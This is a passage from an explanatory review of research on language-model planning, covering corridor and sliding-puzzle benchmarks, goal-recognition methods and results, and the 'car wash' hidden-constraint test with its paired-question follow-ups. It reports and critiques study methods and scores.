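where each θ is a model's ability, each b is the question's difficulty for that ability, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, a strength in one ability cannot make up for a weakness in the other.

The first ability, reasoning about individual actions, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes, improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second, reasoning about what must happen or can never happen over all possible courses of action, hardly improved. Adding a second ability modestly raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers, from 84.7% to 86.1%. Whether the pattern holds for much larger models is unknown.

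#### A corridor with one box

In SokoBench, the player, a box and the goal are in a line in a corridor between 5 and 100 squares long. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. Monti and colleagues drew the corridors with keyboard characters and accepted only the exact sequence of moves. The models' accuracy fell steeply when the solution took more than 25 moves.

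The only decision in the task is when to stop, so a model has to count the characters in the drawing and then write the same move the right number of times. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to counting, and another of their experiments supports this. They gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, so it only had to describe the corridor in PDDL. Its results improved only modestly, although just seven of the 320 runs failed because of a syntax error. In many of the other failures, the planner had correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length.

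The first version of the paper interpreted the decline as "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The abstract of Monti and colleagues' journal version instead attributes it to accumulated errors and mentions counting as a difficulty. The results of Corrêa and colleagues are also evidence against a general limit at 25 moves. Their PDDL tasks list the squares and connections by name, so models don't have to count characters, and several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 actions.

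#### Sliding tiles

Schepanowski and Ling gave four models the same 50 puzzles, with shortest solutions of up to 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% when it was given only the rules and 30% when the prompt also demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle at best. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when it was given up to three more attempts, an explanation of each error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, although 21 would have been enough.

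The type of task probably explains the gap. The age of the model cannot, since GPT-5 had solved 205 of the 360 competition tasks without such help. In Blocksworld, a correctly placed block can stay where it is while the hand builds on top of it, but in a sliding puzzle, putting one tile in place often means moving others out of place again. Sokoban is the closest match to the sliding puzzle in the competition test, and GPT-5 solved only a third of its tasks. The strict rule about repeated boards may also have lowered the puzzle score, since a plan that returns to an earlier state can still reach the goal.

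In another experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, which ruled out illegal moves, yet none of them solved a puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier board. Schepanowski and Ling take this as proof of weak planning. But each call gave the models only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so they could not see which boards they had already visited or the plan behind their earlier moves. A model that could reliably find a short solution would not have needed this information, so the result does show that these models lacked that skill, but not that they cannot follow a plan they have made.

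### Any plan or the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. They acknowledge that finding the shortest plan is much harder and that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, measured the difference with newer models. They asked the models to find, without tools, the shortest solution to puzzles on a four-by-four board, some with blocked squares. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so a solution needs at least as many moves as the sum of the tiles' distances from their places. They kept only boards that had a solution of exactly that length, so they knew it was the shortest possible. In the main test, these solutions took between 10 and 40 moves.

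| Model | Reached the goal (%) | Found a shortest solution (%) | Average extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100.0 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 |

The three strongest models solved every puzzle in all 960 attempts. They also solved every puzzle in a separate set whose shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves, but their solutions were on average 71 to 99 moves longer than the shortest ones, more than double the length.

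These boards are easier than sliding puzzles in general, because each has a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Haiku 4.5, a small model from about the same time as the 8-puzzle study, solved 56% of them, while GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30% of the smaller puzzles in that study on its first attempt. The jump from 30% to 100% therefore overstates the progress, but the large differences between models on identical boards show that much of the progress is real.

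The strongest models may use the goal to decide where each piece belongs and rely on a general method to get it there. Someone who solves a sliding puzzle row by row works this way, and will always finish but rarely in the fewest moves. The models' results follow the same pattern, as does Gemini's habit of taking every stack of blocks apart before building. This explanation is a guess, because Cheng and Ling did not examine how the models found their solutions.

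## Inferring the goal from the actions: goal recognition

Goal recognition tests are the reverse of planning tests. A model is given some of an agent's actions and has to infer the goal. For example, someone who watches a cook whip cream and then heat the oven can guess that the cook is making a cake, and each further action should improve the guess.

In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models guess goals better as they see more actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, identified the right goal in 67.3% of problems when it saw a tenth of the actions and in 96.9% when it saw them all. GPT-4o stayed near 44%. The models' scores are hard to compare because their lists of likely goals differed greatly in length, and the models probably did not all reason before answering.

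### Planning in reverse

In a goal recognition problem, the observer knows the domain, the starting state and a set of candidate goals, one of which is the agent's true goal. It also has an ordered list of the agent's actions, though actions may be missing from any part of it. The observer never sees the state directly.

According to *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026), early programs matched the observed actions against a plan library, which stores known plans for each goal. Such a library resembles a collection of scripts, and it helps little when an agent reaches its goal by a plan that isn't in the library.

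*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the shortest plan, then the shortest plan that includes the observed actions in the observed order. If the two plans are equally long, the goal explains the actions. In one example, an agent is rearranging six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 actions to spell, but only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes the three observed actions.

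This rule assumes that the agent never wastes a step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner replaced it with a probability. For a goal G and observations O, let Δ be the cost of the best plan that includes the observations minus the cost of the best plan that does not. Then

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ),

where β is a positive number that is larger for agents who rarely waste steps. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior, the probability that the observer gave to the goal before seeing anything:

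P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G).

The calculation can be slow. With 20 candidate goals, the planner has to solve 40 planning problems. In the 2010 Blocksworld tests, this took about 20 to 35 minutes per case when the planner searched for optimal plans.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid most of this work by using landmarks, the facts or actions that occur in every plan for a goal. A program finds each candidate goal's landmarks once, scores the goal by the share of them the agent has already reached, and picks the goal with the highest score. The landmarks they count are facts, and the reached ones include facts that were true at the start and facts that must have preceded one the observer has seen. In their example, an agent takes block E off block A and puts it on block D. The goal of spelling RED then scores 6 out of 10,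 BED 5 out of 10 and SAD 5 out of 11.

### A cake or pancakes

Suppose a cook is making either the sponge cake from the first section or pancakes with whipped cream, and the same batter works for both. The cake has six necessary actions. The pancakes have five: mix the batter, heat the pan, fry the pancakes, whip the cream and spoon it on top. For simplicity, this example counts necessary actions instead of facts.

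| Observed action | Landmark score, cake | Landmark score, pancakes | Extra actions, cake | Extra actions, pancakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mix the batter | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Whip the cream | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Heat the oven | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

After two actions, the evidence fits both goals equally well. Pancakes still have the higher landmark score, but only because they have fewer landmarks. Heating the oven identifies the cake as the goal under both methods, because that step is in every plan for the cake and is unnecessary for pancakes.

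The probabilistic version gives a less certain answer. A cook making the cake could have done the same six actions in another order, so Δ is 0 and P(O | cake) is 0.50. For the pancakes, Δ is 1, and with β = 1, P(O | pancakes) is 0.27. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the cake is now 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.27), or 65%. A larger β would bring this probability closer to 100%.

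### Four models against the landmark method

Gusmão and colleagues used problems from four domains. Blocksworld has about 20 candidate goals per problem, and Campus, the easiest domain, has only two. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, has about seven. So does Dock-Worker Robots, where plans average 52 actions. They used 429 problems at each of the four lower levels of evidence and 163 at the highest.

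Each model received the domain and starting state in PDDL, the candidate goals and the observed actions. It had to give every goal a probability, list the most probable goal (or goals, if tied), and then explain its answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the true goal was on that list.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
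| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The change from the top row to the bottom matters more than any single score, because a correct guess can come from the prior alone. Suppose the observer knows that this cook makes pancakes nine times out of ten. In the example above, seeing the oven go on should lower the probability of pancakes from 90% to 83%, and later actions should lower it further. An observer who relies only on the cook's habits will stay at 90% whatever the cook does. Gusmão and colleagues therefore look at whether a model's line rises, which suggests that it is using the evidence, or stays flat, which suggests that it is relying on which goals are usual.

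They also interpret the scores at 10% as measuring what the models already know about the world. This is doubtful for Blocksworld, which supplies more than half of the problems. Its goals are towers of lettered blocks, some of which spell words such as CUT or PAW, and general knowledge is little help in predicting which tower an agent wants to build. A model that beats chance there is more likely to be using the one or two actions it has seen. A run with no observed actions would have measured prior knowledge directly, but the study did not include one.

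GPT-4o did tend to favour whichever goal came first in the list of candidates, a preference unrelated to the evidence.

### Long lists and short lists

A longer list of goals is more likely to include the true one. In Blocksworld, with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS returned an average of 6.6 of the 20.3 candidates. Its list included the true goal 63.1% of the time, compared with 33% for a random list of that length. The landmark method returned only 1.3 goals on average, and its list included the true goal 44.3% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

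Precision corrects for the advantage of returning more goals. Here it is the average share of returned goals that are correct, so a list of four goals that includes the true one scores 25%. If an observer picks k of n candidates at random, the true goal is among them with probability k/n, but the expected precision is 1/n for any k.

| All four domains | Goals returned, 10% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Goals returned, 100% seen | Precision, 100% seen |
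|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 1.3 | 39.4 | 1.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 27.6 | 1.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 32.1 |
| Random choice (estimated) | any | 10 | any | 12 |

GPT-OSS's early lead over the landmark method disappears by this measure. It is behind at every level except the last, where it is slightly ahead.

A long list can be reasonable when there is little evidence. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner tested their exact method on similar Blocksworld problems, also with 20 candidate goals. After seeing a tenth of the actions, it returned six goals on average, and the true goal was always among them. GPT-OSS's lists were about as long but missed the true goal more than a third of the time. The landmark method's lists are short partly by choice, since Pereira and colleagues let the user include goals that score slightly below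 the best one. In their example, a margin of ten percentage points would add BED to RED.

List length also explains the dip at 30%, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by ten points. Its average list shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%, so the model had become more selective rather than worse at using the evidence.

GPT-4o's flat line is misleading for the same reason. Gusmão and colleagues attribute its rising precision solely to shorter lists, but shortening the lists at random would have lowered its accuracy. In Blocksworld, GPT-4o's average list shrank from 5.3 goals to 2.0. Dropping goals at random would have cut its accuracy from 43.5% to about 16%, but it fell only to 41.3%. So GPT-4o did use the extra actions there, though not very well. In Dock-Worker Robots, there is no sign that it did. When it saw the complete plan, it named on average 1.9 of the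 7.3 candidates and was right 25% of the time, about what random choice would achieve.

### Did GPT-5.4 reason at all?

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, which has 21 billion parameters, did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the experiments. The most likely explanation is that GPT-OSS reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not.

GPT-5.4 took about 15 seconds per problem and GPT-OSS usually took more than 90, but these times are not comparable because GPT-OSS ran on an older graphics card in the researchers' own machine. The amount of text each model generated is a better comparison. GPT-OSS generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, GPT-5.4 about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so listing the goals, scoring them and adding an explanation takes roughly 900 tokens. That leaves only about 300 of GPT-5.4's tokens for anything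 else.

Gusmão and colleagues do not report a reasoning setting for any model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 is "none". OpenAI's page for the smaller model, *gpt-oss-20b*, lists only low, medium and high effort. If the researchers left the defaults unchanged, the ranking compares a small model that reasoned with a large one that did not, and is weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do.

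This also weakens one of the study's controls, asking for the scores before the explanation. This order works for a model that answers immediately, but a reasoning model has already compared the goals before it writes the first score.

Qwen 3.5 generated even more tokens than GPT-OSS and did worst, but mainly because it often returned no usable answer, so its low score is weak evidence against this explanation. In Driverlog, it named the true goal in 81% of problems when given 70% of the actions and in none when given all of them, which looks more like a technical or formatting failure than an inability to reason. Where it usually answered, it did well. With complete plans in Dock-Worker Robots, it was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.4, although Qwen has only nine billion parameters. There were only 28 such problems, and the researchers ran each one once.

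### Gaps that the prompt did not mention

The prompt introduced the observations as a list of actions that the agent had performed, with no mention that some were missing. A list with gaps often breaks the rules of the domain. For example, the agent may pick up block E and then block C, although the hand can hold only one block.

Qwen 3.5 classified this sequence as impossible and named no goal. On one problem with such a conflict, GPT-OSS gave all 21 candidates the same probability because the actions were inconsistent with the rules. On another, it ignored the conflict, simulated the visible actions and treated an intermediate state as the final one. GPT-5.4 did better in at least one case. It detected that the agent could not have picked up block P with its hand full, inferred that P ended up on A anyway, and chose the only candidate goal that required this.

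A sentence explaining the gaps might have prevented some of these errors, so the scores on incomplete action sequences partly measure how a model handles an unexplained contradiction. The contradictions disappear when the model sees every action. In each of the three harder domains, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by about 23 points when the share of actions shown increased from 70% to 100%, and the missing explanation may account for some of that increase.

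When every action is visible, the problem also changes, since the model can work out the final state and check which goal holds in it, as in the state-tracking tests. GPT-5.4 failed one such problem because it misplaced one block in a ten-block tower.

In another of its failures, GPT-5.4 misinterpreted the agent's actions. The agent put U on T and then C on U, which spells CUT from top to bottom. GPT-5.4 recognised that this goal was complete but chose CURT because it took the actions to be part of building a larger tower. The cost test shows why this is wrong. CUT takes only the four observed actions. CURT takes six, but at least ten if the plan includes the observed actions, because the agent then has to remove U from T to make room for R. The error is more understandable because the prompt did not say that the agent had finished.

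GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted the problem or the model's own answer. It once gave every goal the same probability, explaining that none of them specified a position for block D, although several did. Another time, it correctly stated that block A was on block W, then chose a goal that required O to be on W. Since the explanations came after the scores, they may not show what caused the errors.

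Gusmão and colleagues used the ordinary names throughout, so it is unknown whether GPT-OSS would do as well with random strings in their place. They expect random strings to hurt the results, because they assume that planning performance collapses under obfuscation. That is no longer true of the strongest models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped only slightly in Corrêa and colleagues' test.

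### What people were trying to do on a phone

Outside formal domains, a model has no list of candidate goals to choose from. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gave models screenshots and actions from people's sessions on websites and Android phones, and asked for a sentence describing what the user wanted. The sessions averaged five to seven steps. To score an answer, the paper split both the model's sentence and the reference into separate facts, such as the destination and date of a flight, and counted how many matched.

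The true goal is less certain in web and phone sessions than in Blocksworld. Someone may choose a flight for its price or for its departure time, and the clicks look the same. In an earlier study that Cohen and colleagues cite, people's descriptions of the goal matched each other for only 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions. In some sessions, the actions don't reveal the goal at all. For example, if the task was to delete every email from a certain sender and there were none, no action shows that the user meant to delete anything.

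The best method had two stages. A small model first summarised each step, using the steps just before and after it as context. A second model, trained for this task, then inferred the goal from the summaries. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on websites and about equally well on phones. Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned through the whole session at once. These models are now old, so the comparison is better evidence about the method than about what current models can do.

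Two of the design choices address a risk also seen in the flat line in Gusmão and colleagues' test, that a model will fill in a likely goal without enough evidence. The researchers had the first model put its guess at the user's intention in a separate field, which they then deleted because early speculation could mislead the second stage. They also found that the second model invented details, because its training examples paired incomplete summaries with complete goals and so taught it to add facts it had not seen. They therefore removed from the training goals every detail that the summaries did not support.

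Cohen and colleagues always showed the whole session, so their results don't reveal whether the guesses improved as the evidence grew. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task better suited to that question. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. After each choice, a program computes how an ideal observer would update its beliefs about the user's preferences. A tester can then check whether each change in the model's beliefs is the size the evidence justifies, which a rising accuracy score alone does not show.

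## Noticing what a goal requires but nobody states: the car-wash question

People who ask a model for advice usually state their goal, unlike the agents in goal recognition tests, and they expect the model to know what the goal requires. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, so the user has to drive.

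In planning terms, washing the car has the precondition that the car is at the car wash, and walking there does not bring the car. The question includes the short distance, which suggests walking, but not the precondition.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to 53 models within days, asking each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 were right. When Wunderlich asked every model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

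Wunderlich published the test for Opper, a company that sells access to language models and tools for adding context to prompts. The post recommends adding context as a remedy, so the company had an interest in making the failure look serious. Opper also published the data, and anyone could repeat the test.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question through the data company Rapidata, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of ten runs, was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the figure doesn't show how consistently any one person would answer. Some people may also have pressed a button without reading carefully.

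A right answer can mislead because the model may have reached it through bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

### Is the question fair?

Some readers objected that the question is unclear. On Hacker News (2026), a site popular with programmers, one commenter pointed out that the car's location is never given. If the car is already at the car wash, the user can walk. Few people with a dirty car at home would need to ask the question, so a reader may also look for an interpretation that makes it sensible.

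One reply is that people leave out what they expect the listener to know. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of 400 help requests with unstated constraints, takes this principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. A chatbot could ask what the user means, but in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the company's scientist Chris Hay objects that constant questions "would get annoying really quickly".

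The models' replies are better evidence against the objection. They typically recommended walking because the distance was short and it would save fuel, and did not suggest that the car was already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 even advised the user to walk there and then drive the car through it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home with the car in the driveway. The model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs, so the car's missing location explains few of that model's failures.

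The original question is less useful as a test now that it is famous. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says in the same article that models have learned it. A later page from Opper shows one model citing the published test to support its answer.

### Buying a gift card at the car wash

A model can also get the right answer by habitually favouring the cautious choice, so Li and colleagues ask each question with and without the hidden constraint. A user who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need to bring the car. A model that used the constraint will now recommend walking, while one that only favours the cautious choice will still answer "drive". CaT-Bench swapped recipe steps for the same reason.

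Selectivity is S = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the probability that a model chooses the constrained action, here driving, when the constraint applies, and p₀ is the same probability when the constraint is absent. Li and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

B = ½ × [p₁ + (1 − p₀)] = (1 + S) / 2.

Across the 100 pairs described below, GPT-5.4 had a p₁ of 0.92 and a p₀ of 0.31, which gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.805. A model that always answers "drive" gets every ordinary car-wash question right, but it has a selectivity of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as flipping a coin.

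Most tests report only p₁. It differs from balanced accuracy by

p₁ − B = ½ × [p₀ − (1 − p₁)].

Here p₀ is how often the model over-applies the constraint, and 1 − p₁ is how often it misses it. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates performance when a model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. GPT-5.4 over-applied constraints 31% of the time and missed them 8% of the time, so its accuracy of 92% is about 11 points higher than its balanced accuracy.

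Wrongly advising a user to walk is worse than wrongly advising them to drive. Someone who walks to the car wash still has a dirty car, but driving 50 metres for a gift card still gets the user the card. A user might therefore reasonably prefer a model that errs towards driving. Selectivity counts both errors equally because it measures whether the answer depends on the constraint, not how useful the advice is.

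### Walking two kilometres to wash a car

Li and colleagues first tested how the distance and the constraint combine. They used seven open models, whose exact probabilities they could read, and compared how likely each was to answer "walk" or "drive" before it wrote any reasoning. The score is

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They calculated it for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once for a trip to wash a car and once for a trip to get coffee.

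For coffee, it makes sense to walk a short way and drive a long way. For the car wash, a model that treats the constraint as decisive should prefer driving at every distance, so its score should always be negative. In six of the seven models, the score for the car wash instead started above zero and fell as the distance grew, much like the score for coffee. The relation was roughly

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ,

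where d is the distance and δ is a shift towards driving that averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The constraint therefore made driving more likely, but at short distances it was too weak to change the answer.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First prefers driving to coffee at | First prefers driving to car wash at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
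| Qwen3 8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3 32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference for walking was weak even when the errand was getting coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that it combines distance and constraint in the same way as the models that fail. This conclusion is less certain than the result for the other six models, because a long distance is an extra reason to drive. The score of a model that fully understood the constraint would stay below zero, which favours driving, but it could also fall with distance.

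The scores measure a model's immediate preference between answers, which may differ from the advice it would give after reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B scored walking above driving even for a 100-kilometre trip to get coffee. GPT-OSS-120B scored driving higher for all six wordings of the car-wash question, but chose "drive" in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where it also had to write a reason.

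### Objects that have to come along

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts that combine misleading cues, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of hidden constraint. They tested 14 models. On the 142 basic prompts in which the constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but they did much worse when an object had to be at the destination:

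| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedural | The shop is closed at that time | 81.7 |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1% of the presence questions correctly, and Llama 4 Scout only 29.4%. Accuracy was higher when the cue was weaker. Across 19 situations, each written with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, average accuracy was 70.0%, 76.1% and 84.3%, respectively. This agrees with the distance experiment, in which a shorter distance made the wrong answer more likely.

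The set also includes 141 prompts without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these. The models could be applying the constraint where it doesn't belong, but the two versions of a prompt often differed in other ways. In the car-wash example, the gift-card version also replaced a road trip with a friend's birthday. Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, only four differed by a minimal edit.

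### One hundred validated pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter set of question pairs, in which the two versions differ by one small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Claude helped draft the questions, and five human raters judged each version. A pair stayed in only if at least four raters agreed on the best action in each version and two human auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

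Of 141 candidate questions, 100 passed. Judging by its label, the gift-card example failed, but Li and colleagues do not report which requirement it missed. Much of the objection about unclear questions no longer applies, because people agreed on the answers to the questions that remain.

Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The table shows seven of them.

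| | Constrained action, constraint present | Constrained action, constraint absent | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
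| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy made them all look better than they were. Counting these errors also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and would have come first, but it placed fourth because it usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 of the 100 pairs. Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of error, usually choosing the constrained action in both versions of 39 pairs and the other action in both versions of 19.

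Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, but the gap between people and the best models is uncertain. The raters scored 0.867, partly because questions were kept or removed based on their answers. That score also falls within the 95% confidence intervals of the four best models.

GPT-5.4 came ninth, possibly because it did not reason before answering. Li and colleagues left every model at its default reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 probably also answered without reasoning in the goal recognition test.

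Models again missed presence constraints most often. Across all ten models, they chose the constrained action 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Over-application was similar for all five kinds of constraint, at 19% to 28%.

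Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" holds for some of them. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in only 47% of its answers to presence questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it every time. These questions come from only 16 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

### Prompts that seem to help

Jo tried to fix the failure by changing the instructions that come before the question. The most successful addition was STAR, a format from job interviews in which the speaker describes the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo ran each version 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

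| Instructions before the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

In the 17 successful runs with STAR alone, the model described the task in terms of the car, for example as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person. According to Jo, stating the task puts the unstated requirement into the text before the model answers.

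A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put STAR into the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching program. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been right in all 100 runs with the short STAR prompt, but with the long prompt it was right in only 0 of 20 runs for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four parts of STAR and concluded that the user had to drive.

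That reply clearly shows reasoning that comes too late, but most of the failures were not like it. Jo also counted how often the replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the long prompt, none of the 20 runs for the first profile mentioned it and seven for the second did, so the model usually missed the requirement altogether. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score was due to the format.

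Both studies used only the version of the question in which driving is right, so an instruction that made the model always answer "drive" would have scored just as well.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts with four models on both versions of their 100 pairs. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions that the goal requires, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model showed an improvement in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In that case, asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.041, from an already high 0.843.

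Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied, but made it over-apply constraints about five percentage points more often, a harm that a test without pairs can miss. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 over-applied constraints 31 points more often and its selectivity fell to about 0.53, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed almost the same.

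On the earlier set of 500 prompts, listing conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from prompts without a constraint. Where the constraint applied, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

These results don't rule out Jo's, because Sonnet 4.5 had failed the car-wash question every time and so had more room to improve than the four models in the paired test, which already answered at least 87% of the constrained versions correctly. Li and colleagues did not test STAR or report separately how the prompts affected presence questions.

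### A judge that enforces the missing constraint

The choice of judge can also create the appearance of over-application. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers that a program had already marked right or wrong. Under one set of instructions, the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and it agreed with the program on all 480.

Under the other condition, the judge also received a note about what the pair was designed to test, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. The same note accompanied both versions, even when the edit had removed the constraint. The judge correctly graded all 360 answers to the versions with the constraint. Of the 120 answers to the versions without it, 96 were right, but the judge marked 95 of those as wrong.

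A researcher who relied on that judge would have concluded that the models over-applied the constraint in 119 of 120 cases, when they had done so in 24. The How2Bench judge compares each procedure with a reference, so it could make similar errors if the goal changed and the reference did not.

This error may have affected an earlier result. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested similar prompts on a looser set of pairs, with a language model as the only judge. They found that the prompts widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by 42 to 48 percentage points on average, almost entirely because over-application increased. On the validated pairs, where a program read the answers, none of the three main prompts changed over-application by more than five points in any of the four models. The earlier judge could have produced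 the increase by enforcing absent constraints, but the different questions and models may also explain it.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A model can mention the unstated requirement and still give the wrong advice. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, then chose "walk".

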